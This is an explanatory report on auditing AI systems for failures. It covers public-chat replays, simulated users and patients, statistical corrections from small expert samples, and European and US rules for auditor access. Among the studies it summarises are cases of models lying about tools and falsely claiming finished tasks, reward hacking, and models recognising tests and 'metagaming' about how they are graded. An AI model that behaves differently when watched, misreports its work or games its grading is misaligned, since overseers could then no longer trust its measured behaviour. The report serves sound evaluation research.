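Simulations will usually miss rare disasters. If a failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million has only about a 10% chance of including it. The researchers suggest oversampling risky conversations and then correcting for the oversampling, and they recommend other kinds of tests for such failures.

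### Public conversations as a stand-in

WildChat is a public collection of about a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its makers gave people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and asked for their consent to publish the transcripts. An auditor can replay these conversations with any model available over the internet. OpenAI tested how well this works by comparing the resulting failure rates with those from private data, and published two analyses that cover different models.

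Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Forecasts from these replays were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private conversations. If an auditor measured 20 failures per 100,000 replies and was off by a factor of 2.44, the real figure would be about 8 or 49. The error was larger for some behaviours.

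In 63.9% of comparisons, WildChat correctly predicted which of two models did worse, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. These models come from one company and often behave alike, which makes them harder to rank than a good model and a bad one.

Outsiders also cannot usually read a model's private reasoning, which can show that the model had identified a statement as false. When the grader could not see this reasoning, the average error for deceptive behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference may have been due to chance.

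The blog post by Sheahan and Carroll adds GPT-5 and an older model, o3, and tracks 19 behaviours. For each behaviour, they ranked the five models by how often they showed it on WildChat and in private data, and the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.57. Ninety-five per cent of the predicted rates were within a factor of 11 of the real ones. GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking on WildChat at about its real rate, even though the old conversations contained none.

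Six of the 19 behaviours seemed closely tied to agents, including fabricated facts, lying about tools and false claims to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors on these six were about 37 times larger than on the others. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6 that the same post gives for the eight deceptive behaviours, which include all six. Presumably a few extreme errors dominate the average behind the 37, and the post used a different kind of average for the 3.6. Larger errors on the agent-related behaviours are still plausible, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting.

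An auditor can use WildChat to learn whether an ordinary chat failure happens about once in a thousand replies or once in a hundred thousand. WildChat can't establish that a system meets a strict limit, and it is a poor basis for judging agents. It may also work less well for other companies' models, because the conversations were originally with ChatGPT.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

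Tests can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, because this evaluation awareness may change how it behaves. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways. They showed each full transcript to a separate copy of the model and asked whether it came from a test or from real use. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and for metagaming, which means thoughts about how someone would oversee or grade its work.

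| | Real use | Replayed conversations | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classed as a test when asked | 5.38% | 5.12% | 99.99% | 100% | 98.9–100% |
| Reasoning mentions being tested | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

Scheming here means secretly working against what the developer or user wants, and reward hacking means getting a good score without properly doing the task.

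The figures near 100% show that these tests are easy to recognise. The copy of GPT-5.2 that classified the transcripts mostly relied on obvious signs, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. But it had been asked whether each transcript was a test, and it could read the whole transcript. The copy being tested may not have considered that question while it was working. In 8 of the 15 scheming datasets, its reasoning never mentioned a test, although the classifier labelled nearly all of those transcripts as tests. Almost all of the 26.8% comes from a single dataset about sabotaging a safety evaluation, a subject that may itself prompt a model to think about tests.

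A model may also recognise a test without behaving differently in it. The researchers had a model read GPT-5.2's reasoning and rate how much the metagaming affected its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 50.5 in the scheming tests and 72.7 in the reward hacking tests, compared with 0.08 in real use. These ratings suggest an effect on behaviour, but they are one model's interpretation of another's reasoning. Measuring the effect would require running the same tasks with and without the signs that reveal a test, then comparing the failure rates. The study did not do this, so an auditor cannot use it to tell whether a measured failure rate is too high or too low.

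Replayed conversations looked almost exactly as realistic as real ones, which is unsurprising because only the last reply was not real. The researchers did not test WildChat conversations or short harmful requests like those in AILuminate. A current model might notice that a WildChat conversation is several years old, but there is no evidence here that it would treat the conversation as a test.

### Agreement with a synthetic test

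One result suggests that entirely synthetic tests can be more informative than these differences imply. Petri, a tool developed by Anthropic, uses a language model to generate long conversations designed to draw out serious misbehaviour, such as deception or resisting oversight. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 WildChat prompts on 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag replies that contained anything misaligned. For the 11 models that also had Petri scores, the two tests' rankings had a correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 pairs of models.

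This is surprising, since WildChat consists mostly of short, ordinary chats. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations but don't know which is right. Ordinary chats may reveal a general tendency that also governs behaviour when the stakes are high. Or Petri's overall score may mostly reflect common faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily, in which case neither test reveals much about rare and serious ones.

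Release dates may explain some of the agreement. Newer models did better on both tests, and any two tests on which scores improve over time would produce similar rankings. Sheahan and Carroll also had to infer some of the models' names on the Petri chart from their release dates. Neither test measures failure rates in real use, so their rankings could agree and still not reflect how the models behave with users.

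The 0.973 is consistent with the paper's 63.9%, because ranking 11 varied models by one overall score is much easier than deciding which of two similar models does one particular thing more often.

### Relying on OpenAI's figures

OpenAI owns the models in the validation studies, the model that graded them and the private data used as ground truth. It would benefit if people accepted its forecasts and saw public chats as a decent substitute for data it does not share. However, its researchers published a 21-fold error and a failed main hypothesis, and they corrected mistakes that had favoured them. They probably would not have done this if they only wanted to promote the method.

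More seriously, people outside the company can't check the real rates, though they can rerun most of the WildChat replays that are compared with those rates.

Using the same grader on both simulated and real replies can also hide errors. Suppose GPT-5 Thinking detects only half of a model's lies in each set. If it counts 200 lies per 100,000 replies in both, the forecast looks perfect, but the true rate is 400. OpenAI had validated its graders for earlier reports, and the paper acknowledges that they may be imperfect. The company could let an outside auditor grade a random sample of the private replies in a controlled environment, and those grades could also be used to correct the grader's bias.

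In the comparison across companies, an OpenAI model judged OpenAI's competitors. Sheahan and Carroll admit that it may have favoured models that follow similar policies. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge, and only 5 of 105 pairs changed order. But o3 is also an OpenAI model and could have the same preferences, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

### Simulated customers

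Replaying a conversation tests one reply at a time. To test a whole conversation, an auditor needs someone to play the user, and simulated users are cheaper and faster than people. τ-bench, a popular test of customer service agents, gives a simulated user instructions, such as to return an order. The agent has to follow the shop's or airline's rules and use its database. Software then checks whether the database ends up in the right state.

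Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the user in 165 of these tasks and compared them with 31 language models playing the same role. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Its success rate was higher with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8%. At that highest rate, the agent failed 22.2% of the time, compared with 36.4% with people, so the simulator understated the failure rate by a factor of 1.6.

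The simulated users were easier to deal with than real people because they gave more details at once, were more polite and complained less when something went wrong. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's. Four models trained specially to imitate people produced lower success rates than real people did, but Zhou and colleagues think this was because those models followed their instructions badly.

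The researchers combined six measures of similarity to people into an index from 0 to 100. The best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with each other. More capable models did not reliably score higher, except among OpenAI's GPT models. In a small trial, telling GPT-5-mini about the known differences between simulators and people made some of its habits more human but lowered its index from 70.9 to 64.6.

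The definition of failure mattered at least as much as the choice of user. People judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the software marked as failures, and judged that it had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of those marked as successes. Some of this disagreement probably comes from known faults in τ-bench's tasks and scoring. An auditor who replaced the simulated users with people but kept the automatic scoring would still get a doubtful failure rate.

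*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested an older agent, GPT-4o, on τ-bench's shopping tasks. Changing only the model that played the customer moved the agent's success rate from 67.0% to 75.9%. An auditor who reports a result from one simulator should therefore expect a different result from another.

They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 tasks of varying difficulty. They sorted the tasks into six levels by how often the agent had succeeded with a simulated user in five attempts, and measured the gap between simulated and human success with

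error = Σ wᵢ |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ and sᵢ are the success rates with people and with simulated users at level i, and wᵢ is that level's share of the human conversations. For Americans, the error was 15.1 percentage points. The overall success rates were much closer, at 45.2% with people and about 50% with simulated users, because errors in opposite directions cancelled out.

Part of the gap on the hardest tasks may result from the study's design. The agent failed all five simulated attempts at each of these tasks, but succeeded 30.8% of the time with American users. An agent with a true success rate of 20% on a task would fail five times in a row 33% of the time, so some of these tasks were probably easier than they seemed.

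The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white Americans who spoke standard American English, and 39.4% of the time with Black Americans who spoke African American Vernacular English. Among people aged 55 and over, the figures were 52.1% and 33.4%, although the older Black group had only 22 members. The simulation error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English, at 20.3 points compared with 11.7. A test with one standard simulated user would not have shown that the agent served some customers much worse.

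Simulated users can also mislead an auditor about why conversations fail. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of those with people. The people misunderstood the task or left out part of it more often than the simulated users did. A developer who fixed only the faults seen in simulation would miss many of the ways real conversations go wrong.

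The people in both studies were volunteers or paid participants pretending to be customers. Someone who has really lost money on a flight may be less patient, so even the human results only approximate real use.

### Simulated patients

Misleading tests have worse consequences in medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Doctors had written the ten cases and agreed on the right level of care for each. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home.

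They also gave the cases directly to the three models, and ran 300 conversations in which a language model played the patient.

| Who used the chatbot | Named no relevant condition | Chose the wrong level of care |
|---|---|---|
| No one; the model received the full case | 5.1% | 43.7% |
| Simulated patients | 39.3% | 42.7% |
| People | Over 65.5% | Over 55.8% |

When people used a chatbot to identify a medical condition, their failure rate was about 13 times the rate found by testing the model alone and about 1.7 times the rate found with simulated patients. They also did worse at this than people without a chatbot, and were no better at choosing the level of care.

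In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers examined closely, the person's first message left out important details. The chatbots still mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but many people did not include it in their final answer. Two people described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

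The simulated patients also did not show which cases people would struggle with. Their success at naming conditions in a case was unrelated to people's success, although ten cases are too few to rule out a modest relationship. They were also too consistent. In 26 of 30 model-case combinations, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one.

Written exam questions were no better at predicting failures. The researchers took 236 questions about the same conditions from a standard medical test. Models sometimes scored over 80% on a topic where fewer than 20% of the people using them got the answer right.

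The conversations took place in 2024, and current models are far more capable. They may ask better questions and explain themselves more clearly, so the failure rates in the table are out of date. But a more capable model could improve its exam score without helping people much more, and only a new trial with people would show how much it helps them.

### Simulating trust in an answer

Some harms depend on whether a person believes the system. In one experiment, people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (Wang and Hu, 2026) later put the same questions to language models. When the AI sounded certain about college mathematics, 90.1% of people relied on it, while one small model did so in 5.2% of its responses and another in 94.8%. When the AI sounded unsure, 14.6% of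 people relied on it, but the second model did so 83.3% of the time.

The best simulator's rates were off by an average of 22.5 percentage points. Its estimates of the differences between subjects, such as mathematics and law, were off by 8.3 points, while assuming no difference between subjects would have been off by only 4.6. Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the human experiment would give an error of 3.5 points. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so the largest current models might do better.

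### Adding real people

Zhou and colleagues still recommend simulators for quick, broad comparisons. They suggest that evaluators then have people complete a smaller set of tasks, including easy and hard ones from every area, and report whether the agents' ranking stays the same.

Testing with human participants needn't be expensive. Bean and colleagues paid each of their 1,298 participants £2.25, or about £2,900 in total, not counting the doctors' and researchers' time. But this kind of testing works only for fairly common failures. If 600 conversations with people produce no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.5% by the rule of three, far above the rates of most of the behaviours that OpenAI tracks.

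## Can a small private sample correct a cheaper estimate?

Auditors with access to private data often have far more cases than experts can read. A language model can grade all of them, but it makes mistakes. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) explains that the automatic grades alone give a biased result, while the few expert grades alone give an imprecise one. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a method that uses the expert grades to measure the grader's bias and then subtracts that bias from the automatic result.

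### Correcting an automatic grader

Suppose an automatic grader reads N private transcripts. It also reads another n, drawn at random from the same source, which experts check too. Let f(X) be 1 if the grader flags transcript X as a failure and 0 otherwise, and let Y be 1 if the experts call it a failure. The estimated failure rate is

(1/N) Σ f(X̃ᵢ) − (1/n) Σ (f(Xᵢ) − Yᵢ)

The first average is the share of the large set that the grader flags. The second is the amount by which the grader overstates failures, measured on the transcripts that the experts checked. The standard error is

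SE = √( σ²(f − Y)/n + σ²(f)/N )

where σ² is the variance of the quantity in brackets. A 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

For example, a grader flags 1.5% of 100,000 transcripts. Experts check another 1,000 transcripts and find that the grader wrongly flagged 8 and missed 2 real failures. On that sample, the grader overstated the failure rate by a net 6 in 1,000, or 0.6 percentage points. The corrected estimate is therefore 0.9%, with a standard error of 0.32 percentage points.

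The experts' labels alone could have given as good an estimate as combining them with the grader. Assuming the grader flagged 15 of the experts' 1,000 transcripts, the same share as in the large set, the experts found 9 failures, including 2 that the grader had missed. That gives an estimated failure rate of 0.9%, with a standard error of 0.30 percentage points.

A better grader makes the estimate much more precise. With 1 false flag and 1 miss, the errors cancel, and the estimate is 1.5% with a standard error of 0.15 points. Using only the expert labels, the standard error would be 0.38 points, and experts would need to check about 6,900 transcripts to match the combined estimate. But the 0.15 figure is based on only two observed mistakes, so the grader's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 0.7%, which would raise the standard error to 0.27 points.

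When failures are rare, this method beats expert labels alone only if the grader makes fewer mistakes than there are real failures. The variance of f − Y is roughly the share of transcripts the grader gets wrong, and the variance of Y is roughly the share that are failures. The grader in the first example was right 99% of the time but still made 10 mistakes, more than the 9 real failures.

Angelopoulos and colleagues compared the method with using expert labels alone on six problems in science and economics. It cut the number of labels needed to reach a conclusion by 15% to 60%. For instance, it needed 189 labels instead of 449 to show that more than a fifth of galaxies have spiral arms. None of the six problems involved anything as rare as most chatbot failures.

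### Getting more from the experts

*PPI++* (2023) improves the method by multiplying every f in the formula by a weight λ that adapts to the quality of the grader. A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 ignores the grader. In the first example, the best weight is about 0.46, which lowers the standard error to 0.24 points.

The auditor can make the estimate even more precise by choosing which transcripts the experts read. A random sample of 1,000 contains only about 15 flagged transcripts. If the experts instead read 150 flagged and 850 unflagged transcripts, and the auditor weights each group by its share of all transcripts, the standard error falls to 0.16 points.

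| Standard error, in percentage points | 8 false flags, 2 misses | 1 false flag, 1 miss |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 expert labels alone | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Original method | 0.32 | 0.15 |
| Best weight on the grader | 0.24 | 0.14 |
| 150 flagged and 850 unflagged transcripts | 0.16 | 0.12 |

Most of the remaining error comes from unflagged failures. Each unflagged transcript that the experts read represents about 116 others, so the estimate changes noticeably if they find one more or one fewer failure.

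All these figures depend on the experts being right and on both sets of transcripts coming from the same population. The grader must also be independent of the transcripts that the experts check, so the auditor should adjust it on other transcripts. If the auditor keeps rewriting the grader's instructions until it agrees with the experts on those 1,000, the grader will make few mistakes there and more elsewhere, and the correction will be wrong.

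### Why this does not work for synthetic cases

*AutoEval Done Right* (2024) applies the same idea to testing AI models. It describes its approach as using "synthetic data", but only the labels are artificial and the inputs are real. The method corrects wrong labels on real cases, so it cannot help an auditor correct for artificial test cases that come from the wrong population.

Suppose a system fails on 5% of real cases but only 2% of synthetic ones. Experts check the grader's work on the synthetic cases and find no mistakes, so the correction is zero and the estimate stays at 2%.

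Adding a few real cases to a large synthetic sample hardly improves the estimate. If the auditor adds 300 real cases to 9,700 synthetic ones, the combined failure rate is about 2.1%, with a misleadingly small standard error of 0.14 percentage points. *Harnessing Synthetic Data from Generative AI for Statistical Inference* (2026) warns against treating the two kinds of data alike.

Adding the measured 3-point gap between the two sets to the synthetic rate gives the same estimate as the 300 real cases alone. The synthetic rate cancels out, since 2% + (5% − 2%) = 5%, and the standard error is still 1.3 points. To gain anything from the synthetic cases, the auditor needs some further link between them and the real ones.

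### Pairing each synthetic case with a real one

An auditor can create a link between synthetic and real results by making each synthetic case from a particular real one. In *Valid Inference with Imperfect Synthetic Data*, Byun, Gupta and colleagues (2025) have a language model write each synthetic text from one real text, so results on the two tend to be related. Their method uses the synthetic results only to the extent that they predict the real ones. If the synthetic results predict nothing, the estimate is as precise as one from the real data alone, at least in large samples.

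Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested pairing on a robot arm. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and built a copy of each in a simulator. The arm tried to pick up the real objects and the copies from matching positions. For one control program, the real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72, and adding 700 simulated objects to 60 pairs saved over 25% of the real trials. A second program, with a correlation of 0.59, saved over 20%. Without the hardest starting position, the second program's correlation fell to about −0.05 and the simulations saved no real trials.

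If ρ is the correlation between the real and synthetic results, pairing can at best cut the variance to 1 − ρ² of its original value, however many synthetic cases the auditor adds. A correlation of 0.6 reduces the number of real cases needed by at most 36%, and one of 0.3 by at most 9%. The guarantee requires the extra synthetic cases to represent the same population as the pairs. In the robot study, the extra cases came from a different collection of objects, so the guarantee holds only if the two collections are alike.

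A hospital could use pairing to test a model that is available only over the internet. It would rewrite 10,000 patients' charts as synthetic ones, send those to the model, and seek permission to send the real versions of a few hundred. The synthetic charts could still reveal information about patients, so the hospital would have to check them before sending them. If the model fails on one chart in 1,000, a few hundred pairs would probably contain no failures, and the hospital couldn't measure the correlation between the real and synthetic results.

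### Reweighting

If the auditor's cases are realistic but come in the wrong proportions, the auditor can reweight them. Let p(x) be the share of cases of type x in the auditor's set and q(x) their share in the private data. Each case then gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

and the weighted average of the failures estimates the private failure rate. The data holder has to release only the shares.

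Suppose an auditor has 10,000 conversations. 90% are ordinary chats, in which the system fails 0.1% of the time, and 10% involve tools, where it fails 2% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.29%. If half of the private conversations involve tools, reweighting the auditor's results to match gives a rate of 1.05%. The standard error is 0.22 percentage points because half of the weight falls on only 1,000 conversations. It would be 0.10 points if the auditor's 10,000 conversations had the same proportions as the private ones.

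Reweighting works only if every type of private case appears in the auditor's set, because no weight can make up for a missing type. It also assumes that cases of the same type fail equally often in both sets, which a small private sample can test. If the system fails on 12 of 200 private conversations that involve tools, the rate is 6% rather than the 2% found in the auditor's set, and the auditor needs narrower types or better cases.

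Angelopoulos and colleagues also give a correction for when failures become more or less common but the grader's habits stay the same. Let s be the share of failures that the grader flags and u the share of good replies that it wrongly flags. If it flags a share r of a new set, the failure rate there is

(r − u) / (s − u)

In the first example, s was 7/9 and u was 8/991. If the grader flags 3% of the next month's transcripts, the estimated failure rate is 2.8%, whereas subtracting the old bias of 0.6 points would give 2.4%. However, s comes from only nine failures, and the uncertainty in s alone means the rate could be anywhere from about 2.3% to 5.6%.

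### Borrowing the gap from other models

An auditor with no real results for a new model may have real and synthetic results for earlier ones. Tan and Zrnic (2026), in *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability*, use the gaps between them. For each of T earlier models, the auditor subtracts the synthetic failure rate from the real one and sorts the gaps from smallest to largest. The interval for the new model runs from its synthetic rate plus the k-th gap to its synthetic rate plus the m-th gap, where

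k = ⌊(T + 1)α/2⌋ and m = ⌈(T + 1)(1 − α/2)⌉

and α is the accepted chance of error. (The brackets mean rounding down and rounding up.) This interval is for the rate that a real sample would show. A wider version covers the rate in the whole population.

The method assumes that the models are exchangeable, so the new model's gap is equally likely to rank anywhere among the earlier models' gaps. A 90% interval needs at least 19 earlier models, and with exactly 19 it runs from their smallest gap to their largest. A hospital that had compared five open-weight models on real and synthetic records could say only that a sixth model's gap had at most a one-in-six chance of exceeding all five.

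Tan and Zrnic tested the method on 73 models from Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They predicted each model's share of wins from automatic votes. Intervals that treated these votes as human contained the real figure for 19% of the models, while the adjusted intervals contained it for all 73. The prompts were real, so this tested only artificial labels. Their survey experiments come closer to testing synthetic cases. They used GPT-3.5's imitations of American voters to predict how warmly voters felt towards various groups in 2020, and adjusted the intervals using gaps measured in 2016. The adjusted intervals contained the real figure 97% of the time, compared with 3% for the unadjusted ones.

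The survey intervals were typically 30 points wide on a scale of 100, which would be too wide to be useful for estimating a failure rate. An auditor of rare failures could work with ratios instead of differences, but the intervals might still be wide. In OpenAI's comparison, 95% of the rates predicted from WildChat were within a factor of 11 of the real rates.

Exchangeability is also doubtful for AI models, because newer ones are usually more capable and may fail on different cases. In the Arena test, each model's interval used gaps from all the other models, including later ones. An auditor can run a stricter test by building each past model's interval from earlier models only and counting how often the interval contains the true value.

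A small real sample from the new model provides another check. If its interval does not overlap with the one from past gaps, the assumption is probably wrong. If the intervals do overlap, Tan and Zrnic keep only the overlap, after splitting the accepted chance of error between the two intervals. *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (Bashari, Lee and colleagues, 2025) offers a more cautious method that falls back on the real data when the synthetic data are poor. It needs no assumption about the quality of the synthetic data, but Tan and Zrnic point out that this limits how much it can gain.

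### A lower limit on the true error

Hoang Thanh and colleagues combine a few hundred real cases with many synthetic ones to find a lower limit on a model's true error rate. Their method, OSYN, divides the possible cases into K regions. With enough synthetic cases, the limit is approximately

G − ε − B

G is the model's error rate on the synthetic cases. ε measures how much its errors on synthetic and real cases differ within each region. B allows for the small number of real cases. If every region contains a real case, B is at least √(ln(1/δ) / 2K), where δ is the accepted chance of error.

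The theorem requires the real cases to be a random sample and the synthetic cases to fall into the regions in the real proportions. G must also be at least ε + B. With 500 regions and a 5% chance of error, B is 5.5 percentage points, so the method gives no useful information about a system that fails 1% of the time. Reducing B to 0.1 points would require about 1.5 million real cases.

The proof also shows that G − ε is at most the error rate on the real cases after reweighting them to match the synthetic proportions, so the synthetic cases contribute little except the weights.

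In the main experiments, Hoang Thanh and colleagues tested eight models on each of three datasets about credit, bank marketing and income. The true error rates were between 9% and 27%. The limit was below the true rate in all 24 tests, by 0.1 to 4.5 percentage points.

However, the tests did not meet the theorem's conditions. In each sample of 500 real cases, 40% came from the less common class, compared with 12% to 24% in the full data. This made the models look worse than they were, which probably offset part of the allowance B. On the income data, the average gap between the limit and the true rate shrank from 1.5 to 0.8 points when the researchers raised the less common class's share to 50%.

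The researchers also trained their main generator on the large real dataset that an auditor in this position would not have. When they trained it on a small sample instead, one model's error rate on the synthetic cases was 46.5%, but its true rate was 10.5%. The limit changed only from 9.5% to 8.3%, which is consistent with the synthetic cases contributing little.

A lower limit on a system's failure rate can show that it fails too often, but not that it is safe. Hoang Thanh and colleagues acknowledge that they have no upper limit, and they have not tried the method on text or images.

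### An audit in stages

Since none of these corrections removes the need for real cases, an auditor should save the private sample for the question that only it can answer:

1. Debug the test on synthetic cases. This catches wrong file formats, crashes and a grader that mistakes refusals for failures.
2. Search widely for failures, using synthetic cases, simulated users, public conversations and deliberate attacks. Write a definition of each kind of failure and build the grader.
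3. Fix the version of the system, the definitions, the grader, the sample size and the number of failures that the system may have and still pass.
4. Draw a fresh random sample of private cases and measure the failure rates.

Failures from the search do not count towards the rate, because the auditor went looking for them. An auditor who plans to pair real and synthetic cases should run a small pilot before the main test. Badithela and colleagues advise checking that pairing reduces the variance before committing to large-scale simulation.

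The size of the private sample depends on the failure rate the auditor wants to rule out. By the rule of three, 3,000 cases without a failure put a 95% upper limit of 0.1% on that rate. But a fairly safe system can fail once by chance, so planning a larger sample and allowing one or two failures is often better. The table gives the sample sizes for a 95% upper limit and the chance that a system passes.

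| Failures allowed | Cases to bound the rate at 1% | Cases to bound the rate at 0.1% | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance if it is a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 475 | 4,750 | 31% | 92% |
| 3 | 776 | 7,760 | 46% | 99% |

An automatic grader reduces this work, but experts still have to read many transcripts. Suppose it flags 60 of 100,000 private transcripts, and experts read all 60 and confirm 40 failures. Those failures are 0.04% of the transcripts, but the grader may have missed others. To show that the total failure rate is no more than about 0.1%, the experts also have to read 5,000 random unflagged transcripts and find no failures, which limits the number missed to about 60.

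## Who grants auditors access, and what makes their findings independent?

An enclave can protect a hospital's records and a company's model weights, but neither the hospital nor the company has to put anything into it. Most audits depend on someone's permission, and whoever gives it can attach conditions. European law has begun to give some testers a right of access, but auditors of the most capable models still mostly depend on invitations.

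### Rights of access in Europe

| Rule | Who can use it | What it offers | Main limit for an outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Health Data Space | Anyone who obtains a permit | Health records | Gives no right to the AI system |
| AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | A general-purpose AI model | Other auditors cannot invoke it |
| AI Act, Article 4a | Companies and institutions that make or use AI | Permission to use sensitive data to look for bias | No other party may access the data |
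| Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Data from very large platforms and search engines | Covers only research on risks to the EU |

The European Health Data Space sets common rules for using health records, including for purposes other than treating the patient. It entered into force on 26 March 2025, according to a flyer from SPMS (2025), an agency of Portugal's health ministry, but most of its rules on such secondary use apply only from March 2029. Each country will have a health data access body that decides who may use which records. The permitted purposes include testing and evaluating algorithms and AI systems, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's summary, *European Health Data Space Regulation sets requirements for electronic health record systems*. Companies can apply as well as academics.

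A hospital that has bought an AI system and would rather not know how often it fails will no longer be able to refuse access to its data on its own. It can object that the data contain trade secrets, but McDermott's *European Health Data Space Regulation enters into force* explains that the access body then decides whether to protect the secrets or refuse the permit.

The auditor will work in a secure environment much like today's trusted research environments and must publish the results within 18 months of finishing. But the audit depends on the model owner supplying a copy of the system that can run there, and an owner that expects a bad result has good reason to decline.

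Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission's AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model to check whether the provider is obeying the law, if documents don't settle the question, or to investigate a serious risk at EU level. The Commission can appoint outside experts to do the evaluation and can fine a provider that refuses access to the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission demand the source code, the weights and everything the provider's own employees can use. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the Commission's queries. This would keep test prompts secret without an enclave, but the regulation gives no method for checking that the logging has stopped. The rules entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings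 Implementing Act*.

Before appointing an expert, the Commission has to consider any ownership, staff or resources the expert shares with model providers, and any contracts between them over at least the previous 12 months. These ties do not automatically disqualify an expert. A strict ban might have excluded many of the people who know most about testing these models, because they learned it by working with developers.

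The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the EU published on 24 July 2026, added Article 4a to the AI Act and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The amended text, in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lets AI providers and deployers use sensitive personal data, such as health or ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct certain biases. They must record why other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. The poor results of synthetic health records for disadvantaged neighbourhoods suggest that synthetic data will often not be enough.

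The same article forbids other parties from accessing the data. Under this rule, a company can check its own system for bias but cannot hand the data to an auditor who wants to repeat the check. The auditor could perhaps instead send code for the company to run, and receive only totals for each group.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also ask the national market surveillance authority to organise a test of a high-risk AI system if its documentation doesn't show whether it has broken the law.

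The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms. Since 29 October 2025, researchers have been able to use its Article 40 to request previously unavailable data from the largest ones (European Commission, *New measures unlock access to data from largest online platforms*, 2025). They must belong to independent scientific institutions and have no commercial ties (UKE, the Polish regulator, *The European Commission has adopted a delegated act on access to data*, 2025), so a commercial audit firm would not qualify.

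A researcher could use Article 40 to study what a platform's recommendation system had shown people, but not to run the system on new cases. *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU's Digital Services Act* (2025), by researchers who took part in policy discussions and a pilot programme, reports that significant barriers to using Article 40 remained when the detailed rules were adopted.

### Invitations to test frontier models

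Apart from the EU's formal powers, government testing of frontier models relies largely on developers' cooperation. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of NIST, test models under agreements with developers. A testing body that depends on such agreements may worry that a developer will respond to a harsh report by withholding access to its next model.

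In June 2026, a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the result as licensing in practice. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July.

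Little of the framework is public. As of early November, the administration was refusing to release information about it (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, November 2026). Without the framework's test methods and results, outsiders cannot use a model's release as evidence of any particular failure rate.

Private evaluators also work by invitation. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the public report.

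In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-level" access, after a similar pledge from Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the organisations that will evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. They will work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises, under protocols for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication.

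NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the pilot appears much more restrictive than Altman's promise. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of evaluators and considers the work worth doing, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise. OpenAI says it is meeting separate commitments under the White House Accord. The evaluators have no legal right to what Altman promised, so they must accept the narrower terms or lose access.

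### AVERI's plan for auditing developers

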